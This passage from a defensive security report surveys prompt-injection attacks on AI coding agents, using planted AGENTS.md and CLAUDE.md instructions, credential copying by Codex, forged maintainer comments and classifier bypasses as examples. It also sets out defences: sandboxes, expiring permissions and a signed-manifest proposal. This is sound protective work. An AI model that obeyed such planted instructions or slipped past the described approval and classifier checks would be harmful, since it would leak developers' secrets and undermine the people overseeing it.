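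Claude Code Action runs Claude Code on pull requests. Anthropic's *Security* guide to the action recommends the safer workflow, with the base branch in the main folder and any proposed files in a subfolder. Instructions in a proposed CLAUDE.md could still reach the agent, because Claude Code normally loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when it reads other files there.

The action also has a safeguard for workflows that start in the proposed branch. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751* records that a pull request could once supply its own tool-server settings and run code on the server. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored these settings from the base branch before starting Claude Code. It also restored the main CLAUDE.md, but in April 2026 the contributor mahangu (2026) pointed out that it missed CLAUDE.md files in subfolders and proposed a fix. Anthropic's lower-level version of the action doesn't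 restore anything.

Copilot code review has moved in the opposite direction. Since July 2026, it has read AGENTS.md, skills and other instructions from the head branch instead of the base branch. GitHub (2026) explains that this lets teams test new instructions before accepting them, which is useful, but it also means a pull request can contain instructions for its own reviewer. The same release put the reviewer behind a firewall by default, except on servers that customers run themselves. A firewall makes it harder to send data out, but it can't stop the reviewer from overlooking a security flaw, as Codex did when Li and colleagues added an override file.

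The sample workflow in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* copies the project as it would look after accepting the pull request, then reads the reviewer's prompt from a file in that copy. A pull request that edits this file can therefore change the reviewer's instructions, though by default only people with write access to the repository can start the action. For the reviews that OpenAI hosts itself, it documents that Codex follows the AGENTS.md nearest to each changed file, but not which branch that AGENTS.md comes from.

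Base-branch loading has little downside, except that developers can't try out new instructions before merging them. But the proposer's words still reach the model, because review agents also receive the pull request's title, description, comments and edited lines (Microsoft, 2026). Base-branch loading also doesn't help if an attacker has already used a stolen account to put hostile text in the base branch.

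### Asking before risky commands

A harness can let the agent read freely but require approval before it runs a risky command. This works only if whoever reviews the request can recognise the danger.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, an AI check that replaces most permission prompts in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

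Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so they may have been more careless than usual. But the gap is so large that the classifier is probably better than a tired person at spotting an obviously dangerous command.

Risky actions are harder to catch when it is unclear how much the user has authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from April 2026, used tasks of this kind. The classifier missed a far higher share of risky actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, partly because it didn't check some file edits. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which appears to cover the same test, puts the share missed at 81% across 128 scenarios. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. But AI Now's fake security checker also got past classifiers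 in both Claude Code and Codex, which shows that a convincing story can get past the classifier as well as mislead the agent.

In July 2026, a company called Trajectory Labs tested 72 attacks for Anthropic. The agents were using a web browser, so the results are relevant here mostly for what they show about classifiers. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks off, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. Automatic review made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

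Anthropic also has "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. The classifier must still recognise that a command would take one of these actions, so a hard deny is weaker than a blocked network connection.

Frequent permission prompts also weaken security, because people turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A classifier interrupts much less. Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, which would be about two in a session of 500 actions.

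### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can use, regardless of the purpose. Sandboxing stopped OpenDevin from leaking the file in Kao and colleagues' tests.

How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) describes a test by Backslash Security in which an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction for Codex to copy a file of cloud credentials before each task. In interactive mode, Codex would have asked before running the command. In `exec` mode, which is meant for automated work, it copied the file without asking and then answered an unrelated request as usual.

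The sandbox was on, but it limited where Codex could write, not what it could read. It also blocked the network by default, so the credentials stayed on the machine unless the user had allowed connections. In current versions of Codex, the model refuses this instruction, but Waizman warns that a disguised version might still work.

Waizman objects that Codex's safeguards depend on the mode. To some extent they have to, because nobody is there to answer a prompt during an automated run, but that is a reason to make the sandbox stricter in `exec` mode, especially about reading. Mistral says its coding agent, Vibe, asks before a tool reads anything outside the working folder, or any `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords. This protection also disappears if the user has chosen to approve everything automatically.

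A sandbox can't restrict code that runs outside it, such as the Git helper programs that Manifold found or an editor task that runs after the agent has closed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Installing the date library, for example, requires a connection to a package server. Once the developer allows that connection, a planted instruction can lead the agent to fetch a malicious package over it.

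### Permissions that expire

An agent often needs a file or password for only part of its task. Automated jobs already put time limits on some permissions. For workflows that outsiders can start, Anthropic recommends the access token that GitHub creates for each job, which stops working when the job ends. An attacker who stole a personal token could keep using it long afterwards.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, applies the idea to individual files and actions. In his example, an agent has to add a timeout option that affects two source files. A written contract states what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, and what is forbidden. A program called PORTICO then sits between the model and its tools:

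1. The agent starts with access to the first source file, its tests and the test command.
2. When it needs the second file, it sends a request. PORTICO checks the contract and issues a temporary handle, a reference that the agent must use to read or edit the file.
3. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle.
4. If the agent tries to use the handle again, perhaps because of a planted instruction, PORTICO refuses.

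PORTICO extends the model's access only on evidence from outside the model, such as a test result or a person's approval. The model's own claim that it needs more time does not extend it.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with simpler limits, mainly using the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B. One set of tests placed tempting but forbidden resources within reach, and another contained tasks that needed extra access partway through.

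| Limit | Runs with a forbidden action | Tasks completed when extra access was needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of allowed tools and paths | 82% | 97% (180 of 185) |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% (180 of 185) |
| PORTICO without temporary grants | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO | 0% | 87% (161 of 185) |

The sandbox did badly because it couldn't distinguish the files the task needed from others in the same workspace. The same contract determined what PORTICO blocked and what counted as forbidden, so its zero is less impressive than it looks. Santos-Grueiro also tested an otherwise identical system whose permissions didn't expire. That system let the agent reuse old access in all 10 runs, while PORTICO refused in all 10. This confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often old access causes harm. In 14 tasks on real Python projects, no agent took a forbidden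 action, with or without the limits.

Expiry makes the agent less useful. Besides the 19 lost tasks shown in the table, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs in a supplementary test, while a version without expiry completed all 42. Sometimes access ended too early, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for it again. Somebody also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. Cancelling access doesn't remove what the agent has already read, so a password can remain in the context after the permission has expired.

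### Which limits hold when the model is deceived

A limit holds against a deceived model if something else enforces it and the planted text can't change the rule.

| Limit | Does it hold if the agent's model is deceived? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | only if it recognises the attack and blocks the file | false alarms |
| Role training | no | little for the user |
| Trust prompt | yes, for project settings, until the user says yes | a decision based on little information |
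| Base-branch loading | yes, for instruction and settings files that nobody has accepted yet | no early testing of new instructions |
| Human approval | only if the person notices the danger | frequent interruptions |
| Classifier approval | often, but the same text may deceive both | some wrongly blocked actions |
| Sandbox | yes, for the files and connections it blocks | setup work and blocked tasks |
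| Expiring permissions | yes, for tools that the monitor controls | written contracts and unfinished tasks |

For the date library, the strongest practical choice is probably an isolated machine that holds no personal files or passwords and can connect only to the package servers. An agent that tried to follow a README instruction to send private files to a stranger would have no private files to send and no connection to the stranger's server.

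The same setup wouldn't stop the agent from installing an unnecessary package or adding a security flaw while fixing the bug. Both look like part of its assigned work, so the developer still has to check the result before using it anywhere else.

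## How could a repository declare where its files come from and what authority they have?

Sandboxes and approval rules mostly treat all project text alike, because the harness can't distinguish a rule the maintainers agreed on from a line a stranger added. A project could supply this information in a declaration file that lists which other files may instruct agents and how the harness can check who wrote them. No widely used agent seems to read such a file yet, but several existing tools and proposals include parts of one.

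### What a declaration would need to include

For the date library, with its README.md, CONTRIBUTING.md, AGENTS.md, .vscode/tasks.json and local .git/config, a declaration would have to settle at least these points:

- which files may instruct agents, and how to treat files it doesn't list
- who may change those files, and how many people must approve a change
- which folders and actions each file covers
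- which instruction wins in a conflict
- how the maintainers withdraw a grant of authority, and when it expires if they do nothing

Files that the declaration doesn't list matter because harnesses look for many different filenames. Li and colleagues got Codex to approve a flawed change by adding an override file that the maintainers had never mentioned. If agents treat unlisted files only as information, not as instructions, maintainers don't need to know every filename that every harness recognises.

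A declaration's designers can easily forget that authority may need to be withdrawn. A developer may work for months from a copy she cloned before the maintainers removed a hostile colleague, and the declaration in that copy would still grant that colleague authority. Her harness would need a current list of withdrawn grants or, failing that, an expiry date in the declaration.

Maintainers also can't grant authority over the rest of a contributor's machine. If *P* is the set of actions that the project's files may direct, and *U* is the set that the user or her employer allows, the agent should act without asking only on actions in both sets:

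allowed without asking = *P* ∩ *U*

Maintainers can shrink this set by leaving an action out of *P*, but their declaration cannot enlarge *U*. A stranger's declaration is therefore fairly safe to accept if *U* is small. This limit gives little protection to a developer who has turned off permission checks, because *U* then contains almost everything.

### Provenance and authority

A file's provenance doesn't determine its authority. Git may reliably record who wrote each line of the date library's README, but the maintainers may still not want agents to follow instructions in it. A contributor nobody has met may also propose a useful test instruction, which gains authority when the maintainers accept it.

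A digital signature is evidence only of where a file came from. NVIDIA's guide to checking the skills it publishes, *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, warns, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." A maintainer can sign a harmful file by mistake or because someone has deceived her about what it does. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* argues that a harness should treat every skill, whoever signed it, as untrusted code until a separate process has verified it. Without that verification, a person would have to approve every irreversible action and would soon do so out of habit.

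Provenance is still useful. Claude recognised hackerbot-claw's attack partly because it could see that the pull request had just changed CLAUDE.md. After an account theft like Miasma's, a reliable record of where files came from would also help maintainers find every change made from the stolen account.

### Tools that do part of the job

Developers can already use several tools to check where files come from or control who changes them, but none limits what an agent may do because of a file's contents.

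| Tool | Evidence of who changed a file | Limits who may change it | Limits what it may direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-owner rules and protected branches | the hosting platform's log | yes | no |
| Signed commits | the signer's key | no | no |
| gittuf | the signer's key | yes, by file or folder | no |
| SLSA attestations | the platform's record | yes, at higher levels | no |
| Hash baseline | none, only that the file changed | no | no |
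| Signed agent skills | the publisher's certificate | no | no |
| Agent Trace | an unsigned label | no | no |

The last column is probably empty because people designed most of these tools for code. Once a project accepts a build script, the script's contents largely determine what it does. A sentence in a README has no such fixed effect, so accepting it determines much less about what an agent will do.

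On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists the people responsible for particular paths. A project can protect its main branch so that changes to those paths need an owner's approval before they are merged. The date library's maintainers could protect AGENTS.md this way today, and probably should.

These rules apply only to changes that pass through the platform, so they would not have stopped the package in NVIDIA's demonstration, which wrote its AGENTS.md without a commit or a pull request. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* that such a package could put its text in any project folder from which Codex loads instructions.

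Git's record of authorship is weak, as Miasma's falsely attributed commit showed. gittuf, a project that adds security rules to Git, ignores the recorded name and email address and identifies people by their signing keys. A signing key is a secret that lets its holder mark a commit in a way that others can check but can't imitate. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) explains that Git can verify these signatures but has no way to distribute and manage the list of keys to trust. A valid signature on a commit that changes AGENTS.md could therefore belong to a maintainer or a stranger.

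gittuf adds that list, and repository owners can use it to distribute and revoke keys. Its rules can cover individual files, so the date library could require two of its three maintainers to approve any change to AGENTS.md. Every developer can check the rules on her own computer, which means that a harness could too. In tests on repositories as large as those of Git and Kubernetes, Yelgundhalli and colleagues found that gittuf added less than 4% to storage and took under 0.59 seconds to verify each push.

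Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard for showing how software was made. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels of requirements. Level 1 requires only version control. At level 2, the hosting platform also preserves the history and issues attestations, which are tamper-resistant statements of who changed the project and when. At level 3, the hosting platform continuously enforces the project's own technical rules, and at level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch. Tools can exchange attestations in a format called in-toto. In January 2024, OpenSSF (2024), the foundation that hosts gittuf, reported plans to connect gittuf with in-toto so that gittuf could support SLSA.

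A SLSA level 4 attestation would be good evidence that no outsider slipped a line into AGENTS.md. But it covers a version of the whole project and doesn't identify which files instruct agents. SLSA also doesn't cover versions from before a project joined, so an older planted instruction could survive in a project with a high level. Projects may let trusted bots skip the two-person review if nobody can unilaterally influence the bot. An AI agent that reads strangers' bug reports would have difficulty meeting that condition.

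SLSA lets organisations add their own properties to an attestation and define what those properties mean. A project could add a property recording that somebody had reviewed its agent instructions, but this would help only if harness vendors agreed to look for it.

A much simpler method is to keep a baseline of file fingerprints, or hashes, like those in Mindgard's proposal for trust prompts. The scanner that Alfred and Bob built stores hashes of 116 instruction and hook files from 43 repositories, and examines a file only if it is new or its hash has changed. It caught all 10 hostile files that they planted as a test, and wrongly flagged 3 of the 116 real files. But they wrote both the planted files and the checks, and a scanner that catches only three quarters of such files would still catch all 10 about once in 18 tries.

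Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their baseline accepts whatever files exist on the first day, including poisoned ones. GitHub's *Agent Supply Chain Integrity* (2026), a skill for protecting agent plugins, similarly records the hash of every file in a list called INTEGRITY.json. An attacker who can rewrite the plugin can also rewrite the list to match, unless the developer signs the list or keeps it somewhere else.

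NVIDIA's signatures for skills cover the entire folder, because a skill's scripts matter as much as its written instructions. With strict checking, verification fails if anyone adds a file after signing. In its article on verified skills, NVIDIA says that many catalogues can identify who uploaded a skill, but far fewer let developers check the skill after downloading it. Verification needs a certificate, which NVIDIA distributes through its public skills repository on GitHub. Someone who took over that repository could replace both the certificate and the skills, and a new user would have no earlier copies to compare them with.

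Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording whether a person, an AI model or both wrote each range of lines. It can also identify the model and link to the conversation that produced the text. Agents draft or edit many instruction files, and these records would let a maintainer look up where a strange rule came from. But the format has no signature field, so a record is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. It also has no field for whether a maintainer approved the text.

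### Proposals for new manifests

AGENTS.md has no fixed fields for declaring where a file comes from or what authority it has. It is plain Markdown, and the sample on its website consists of headings such as "Testing instructions" followed by ordinary bullet points. No one seems to have formally proposed adding trust or signature fields. The Prompt Shelf recommends assigning explicit trust levels to AGENTS.md files, but this is informal advice. The Agentic AI Foundation would be the obvious body to adopt a standard field. According to its AGENTS.md page, contributors come from 119 organisations, so agreement might take a while.

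*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) contains the most developed proposal for a project-wide governance file. It begins with an audit of 50 public GitHub repositories, chosen to represent different kinds of project. Of these, 29 (58%) had instruction files for agents, and half had at least one rule or other sign of AI governance. Only 10% had anything that classified contributions by risk, and only 4% specified what evidence an AI-assisted or high-risk change needed.

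No repository in the sample had a single arrangement covering risk, evidence, human accountability and review. Gao and colleagues set this criterion and then designed a file that meets it, which makes the result less striking. The sample was not random, so the percentages can't be extended to GitHub as a whole.

The Agent Governance Manifest consists of a document for people and a structured version for software. It divides a project into risk zones and specifies what a contributor must supply for each, such as test results, known limitations or a statement that a person has checked the change. The contributor's agent can prepare this evidence, and the contributor confirms it. Maintainers then see what is missing and decide whether to accept the change.

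In the main trial, 15 technically experienced people each reviewed five changes with an AI agent, using ordinary materials for some changes and materials based on the manifest for others. They gave the change the project's correct risk label in 37 of 38 reviews with the manifest-based materials, compared with 15 of 37 with the ordinary ones. They also rated the manifest-based materials more helpful, at 6.14 out of 7 compared with 3.27.

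This was a fairly easy test for the manifest because the materials that came with it included a summary of the risk, while the ordinary materials left reviewers to infer categories that the project had defined. The trial therefore shows that reviewers and their agents can use this information when they have it, but not that they make better decisions about whether to merge real changes.

In a separate trial, another 15 people and their agents prepared evidence for 45 changes. All 45 evidence packages had the right risk label and review status, and 41 passed a strict format check. No one changed the agent's risk label or evidence when confirming them. The agents' drafts may have been correct, but we can't tell from the trial whether people would have caught a wrong one.

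The manifest governs contributions but doesn't determine which files an agent obeys, so a harness could comply with it fully and still load a stranger's override file. The prototype's risk zones also class documentation-only changes as low risk, so changes to AGENTS.md would get the lightest review if a project classed it as documentation. Projects can set their own zones and should put instruction files in a higher-risk one. Gao and colleagues add that projects wanting protection from fabricated evidence need other measures, such as signatures.

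Li and colleagues approach the problem from the harness. They want vendors to provide a context manifest that states each source's role, scope and loading rules, and they compare it to the lists of components that software companies publish for their products.

Vendors' context manifests would be more useful alongside a declaration from the project. A simple program could then compare the files that a harness loads as instructions with those the maintainers have declared as instructions, and list any mismatches before a session starts. Files that are loaded but not declared, such as an unexpected GEMINI.md several folders down, have influence that nobody granted. If a declared file isn't loaded, the agent will receive its rules only if it happens to open the file.

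### What a plain statement can achieve

A sentence in an instruction file can reduce attacks even if no software enforces it. Day and colleagues gave ten repositories an AGENTS.md with a rule against running scripts, shell commands or setup helpers found in project files, and left the planted instruction in the README. The attack success rate fell from 25.7% in 1,000 sessions without the rule to 10.2% in 1,000 sessions with it. In 17% of the sessions with the rule, the model mentioned the "security policy" in its reasoning before declining to run the script.

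The rule still failed in about one session in ten. It interfered little with the task in this experiment because the agent only had to explain the codebase. An agent asked to install the project might have to break the rule or leave the job unfinished. And since the rule is a sentence in AGENTS.md, an attacker who can edit that file can delete the rule.

Plain text is a poor way to record where something came from, because an attacker can forge it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make a model mistake a stranger's text for trusted information about where content came from. In one, an attacker's comment on a GitHub issue contained text that looked like a separate comment from a maintainer. This could lead Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run the attacker's commands.

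Choi and colleagues express the attack as an equation. *I* stands for the instructions, *T* for trusted data such as an author's name, *U* for untrusted data such as the body of a comment, and *A* for the attacker's text:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The attacker can add text only to *U*, but the model responds roughly as if that text were part of *T*. Ordinary software avoids this confusion by following exact rules about where one field ends and the next begins. Models infer boundaries from how the text looks, and they accepted even imitation boundaries that a conventional program would reject. Across six models, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests with JSON, a common data format. Defences that held the success rate of ordinary planted instructions to 0.7% or less let through up to 50.0% of these attacks.

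A line such as "Approved by the maintainers" at the top of a file is useless as proof. The harness has to check the file's origin with ordinary software and keep the result separate from the file's text. The model may still misread a label in its context, so leaving out unapproved instructions is safer than including them with a warning.

### Who vouches for the declaration?

A declaration is a project file, so anyone who can change it can give authority to other files, including new ones they add. Some skills already grant authority this way, through headers that approve tool use in advance. Signing the declaration doesn't remove the problem if the list of trusted keys is in the same repository, because an attacker can replace the list too.

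A declaration, like Git's `safe.directory` list, needs a starting point outside the project that the software already trusts. Security engineers call this a root of trust, and it could be the hosting platform, the user, their employer or a signing key.

The hosting platform is the most convenient choice because GitHub already records which accounts can approve changes, and the developer has nothing to set up. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a product that uses the platform this way to remove untrusted GitHub content before it reaches an agent.

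But users can't independently check that the platform enforces a project's rules. On most platforms, one privileged person can turn off a rule, make a forbidden change and turn the rule back on. "They can just edit the policy, granting themselves certain privileges," Reza Curtmola, one of gittuf's designers, told NJIT, his university. The platform also can't verify a folder that arrives in a zip file.

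The user has the best claim to decide what happens on her computer, but she usually knows the least about a stranger's project. Her harness could store the maintainers' keys when she first clones the project and warn her if they change. Like Alfred and Bob's baseline, this protects her from later changes but not from a project that was malicious from the start.

An employer can do that work once for all its developers. A security team could decide which projects' instructions to accept and put the keys in managed settings that no repository can override. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes a related check for agent cards, documents that describe AI agents to other software. The system verifies the card's signature and then checks that the signer is the expected one. A managed list of accepted keys only helps people whose employer maintains one, which excludes most volunteers.

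A signing key can work across platforms and on copied folders, but someone still has to tell the developer whose key it is. She may get it from the project's GitHub page, in which case she depends on GitHub for her first copy. After that, the key can protect her even if a worm steals a maintainer's GitHub token. The worm could push a new AGENTS.md, but it couldn't sign the file without also stealing the signing key.

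Requiring more than one key helps further. Suppose each of three maintainers has an independent 1% chance of having her key stolen. The chance that at least one key is stolen is about 3%, but the chance that at least two are stolen is only about 0.03%. The real benefit would be smaller, because a worm that reaches one maintainer may well reach her colleagues. A library with one maintainer can't use this protection.

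An attacker who controls the server could also keep supplying an outdated AGENTS.md, with valid signatures, from before the maintainers removed a dangerous instruction. The gittuf threat model excludes this attack on the assumption that developers on a project talk to one another and would notice. Someone who has just cloned a stranger's library isn't in touch with its developers, so her harness needs to enforce an expiry date on signatures.

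For an unfamiliar project, it is probably best for the platform to supply the keys the first time, for the harness to store them outside the repository, and for the user's or employer's permissions to limit what any signed file can direct the agent to do.

### An example manifest for the date library

The following manifest is an illustration. No current agent supports the format.

```yaml
# ILLUSTRATIVE EXAMPLE ONLY
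project: date-library
expires: 2027-06-01
approval: 2 of 3 maintainer keys  # keys stored in the user's settings

files:
  AGENTS.md:
    use: instructions
    folders: [src, tests]
    commands: [make test]
  CONTRIBUTING.md:
    use: instructions
    topics: [commit messages, pull requests]
  README.md:
    use: information
  .vscode/tasks.json:
    use: settings
    agent_may_edit: false
  .git/config:
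    use: none  # reject a copy that arrives with the project

unlisted_files: information
conflict_order: [AGENTS.md, CONTRIBUTING.md]  # user and employer come first
withdrawn_keys: []
```

Two maintainers must sign each version of the manifest and of the files it lists as instructions or settings. The README doesn't need signatures because it has no authority. An agent can still read and propose its installation steps, but the harness asks the developer before running any command that isn't on the list.

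The harness can reliably control which files it loads as instructions, but it has less control over what each file can direct the agent to do. If the agent proposes `make test`, the harness can't determine whether the proposal came from AGENTS.md or from a planted line in the README, so it can only apply one list of permitted commands to the whole session. Permitting a command by name also doesn't limit what it does, since `make test` runs whatever the project's build and test files contain.

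Suppose a stranger sends a pull request that adds AGENTS.override.md, with an instruction to skip security checks in one folder. A maintainer downloads the proposal and starts her agent there:

1. The harness checks the signatures on the manifest and AGENTS.md against the keys in her settings. Both are valid, because the stranger hasn't changed either file.
2. It finds AGENTS.override.md, which the manifest doesn't list, and so doesn't load it as instructions or let it replace AGENTS.md.
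3. If the stranger has also edited the manifest to list the new file, the edited manifest lacks the maintainers' signatures. The harness rejects it and uses the last signed version from the main branch.

The manifest stops this attempt to gain authority. It would also stop a package that rewrote AGENTS.md during installation, because the new text wouldn't match the signatures. It wouldn't stop a package that could change the keys in the developer's settings. The override file's text can still reach the model as part of the change under review, and the model might treat it as true.

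A hostile maintainer is harder to stop. Suppose one of the three adds a line to AGENTS.md telling agents to send test logs to an outside server, supposedly to help diagnose failures. Her key is valid, but the harness rejects the file unless a colleague signs it too. In Yang and colleagues' study, reviewers raised a concern about the instruction file in only 27.6% of pull requests that changed one, so a colleague might well approve the change without much thought.

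Once the hostile line has two signatures, the harness can't distinguish it from a legitimate instruction. A level 4 SLSA attestation would also correctly record that two trusted people had accepted it. The upload command isn't on the permitted list, so the harness would still ask the developer before running it. But if the maintainer hid the upload in the project's tests and got a colleague to approve that, the agent would trigger it by running `make test`, which the manifest allows. The developer would then depend on her sandbox to block the connection.
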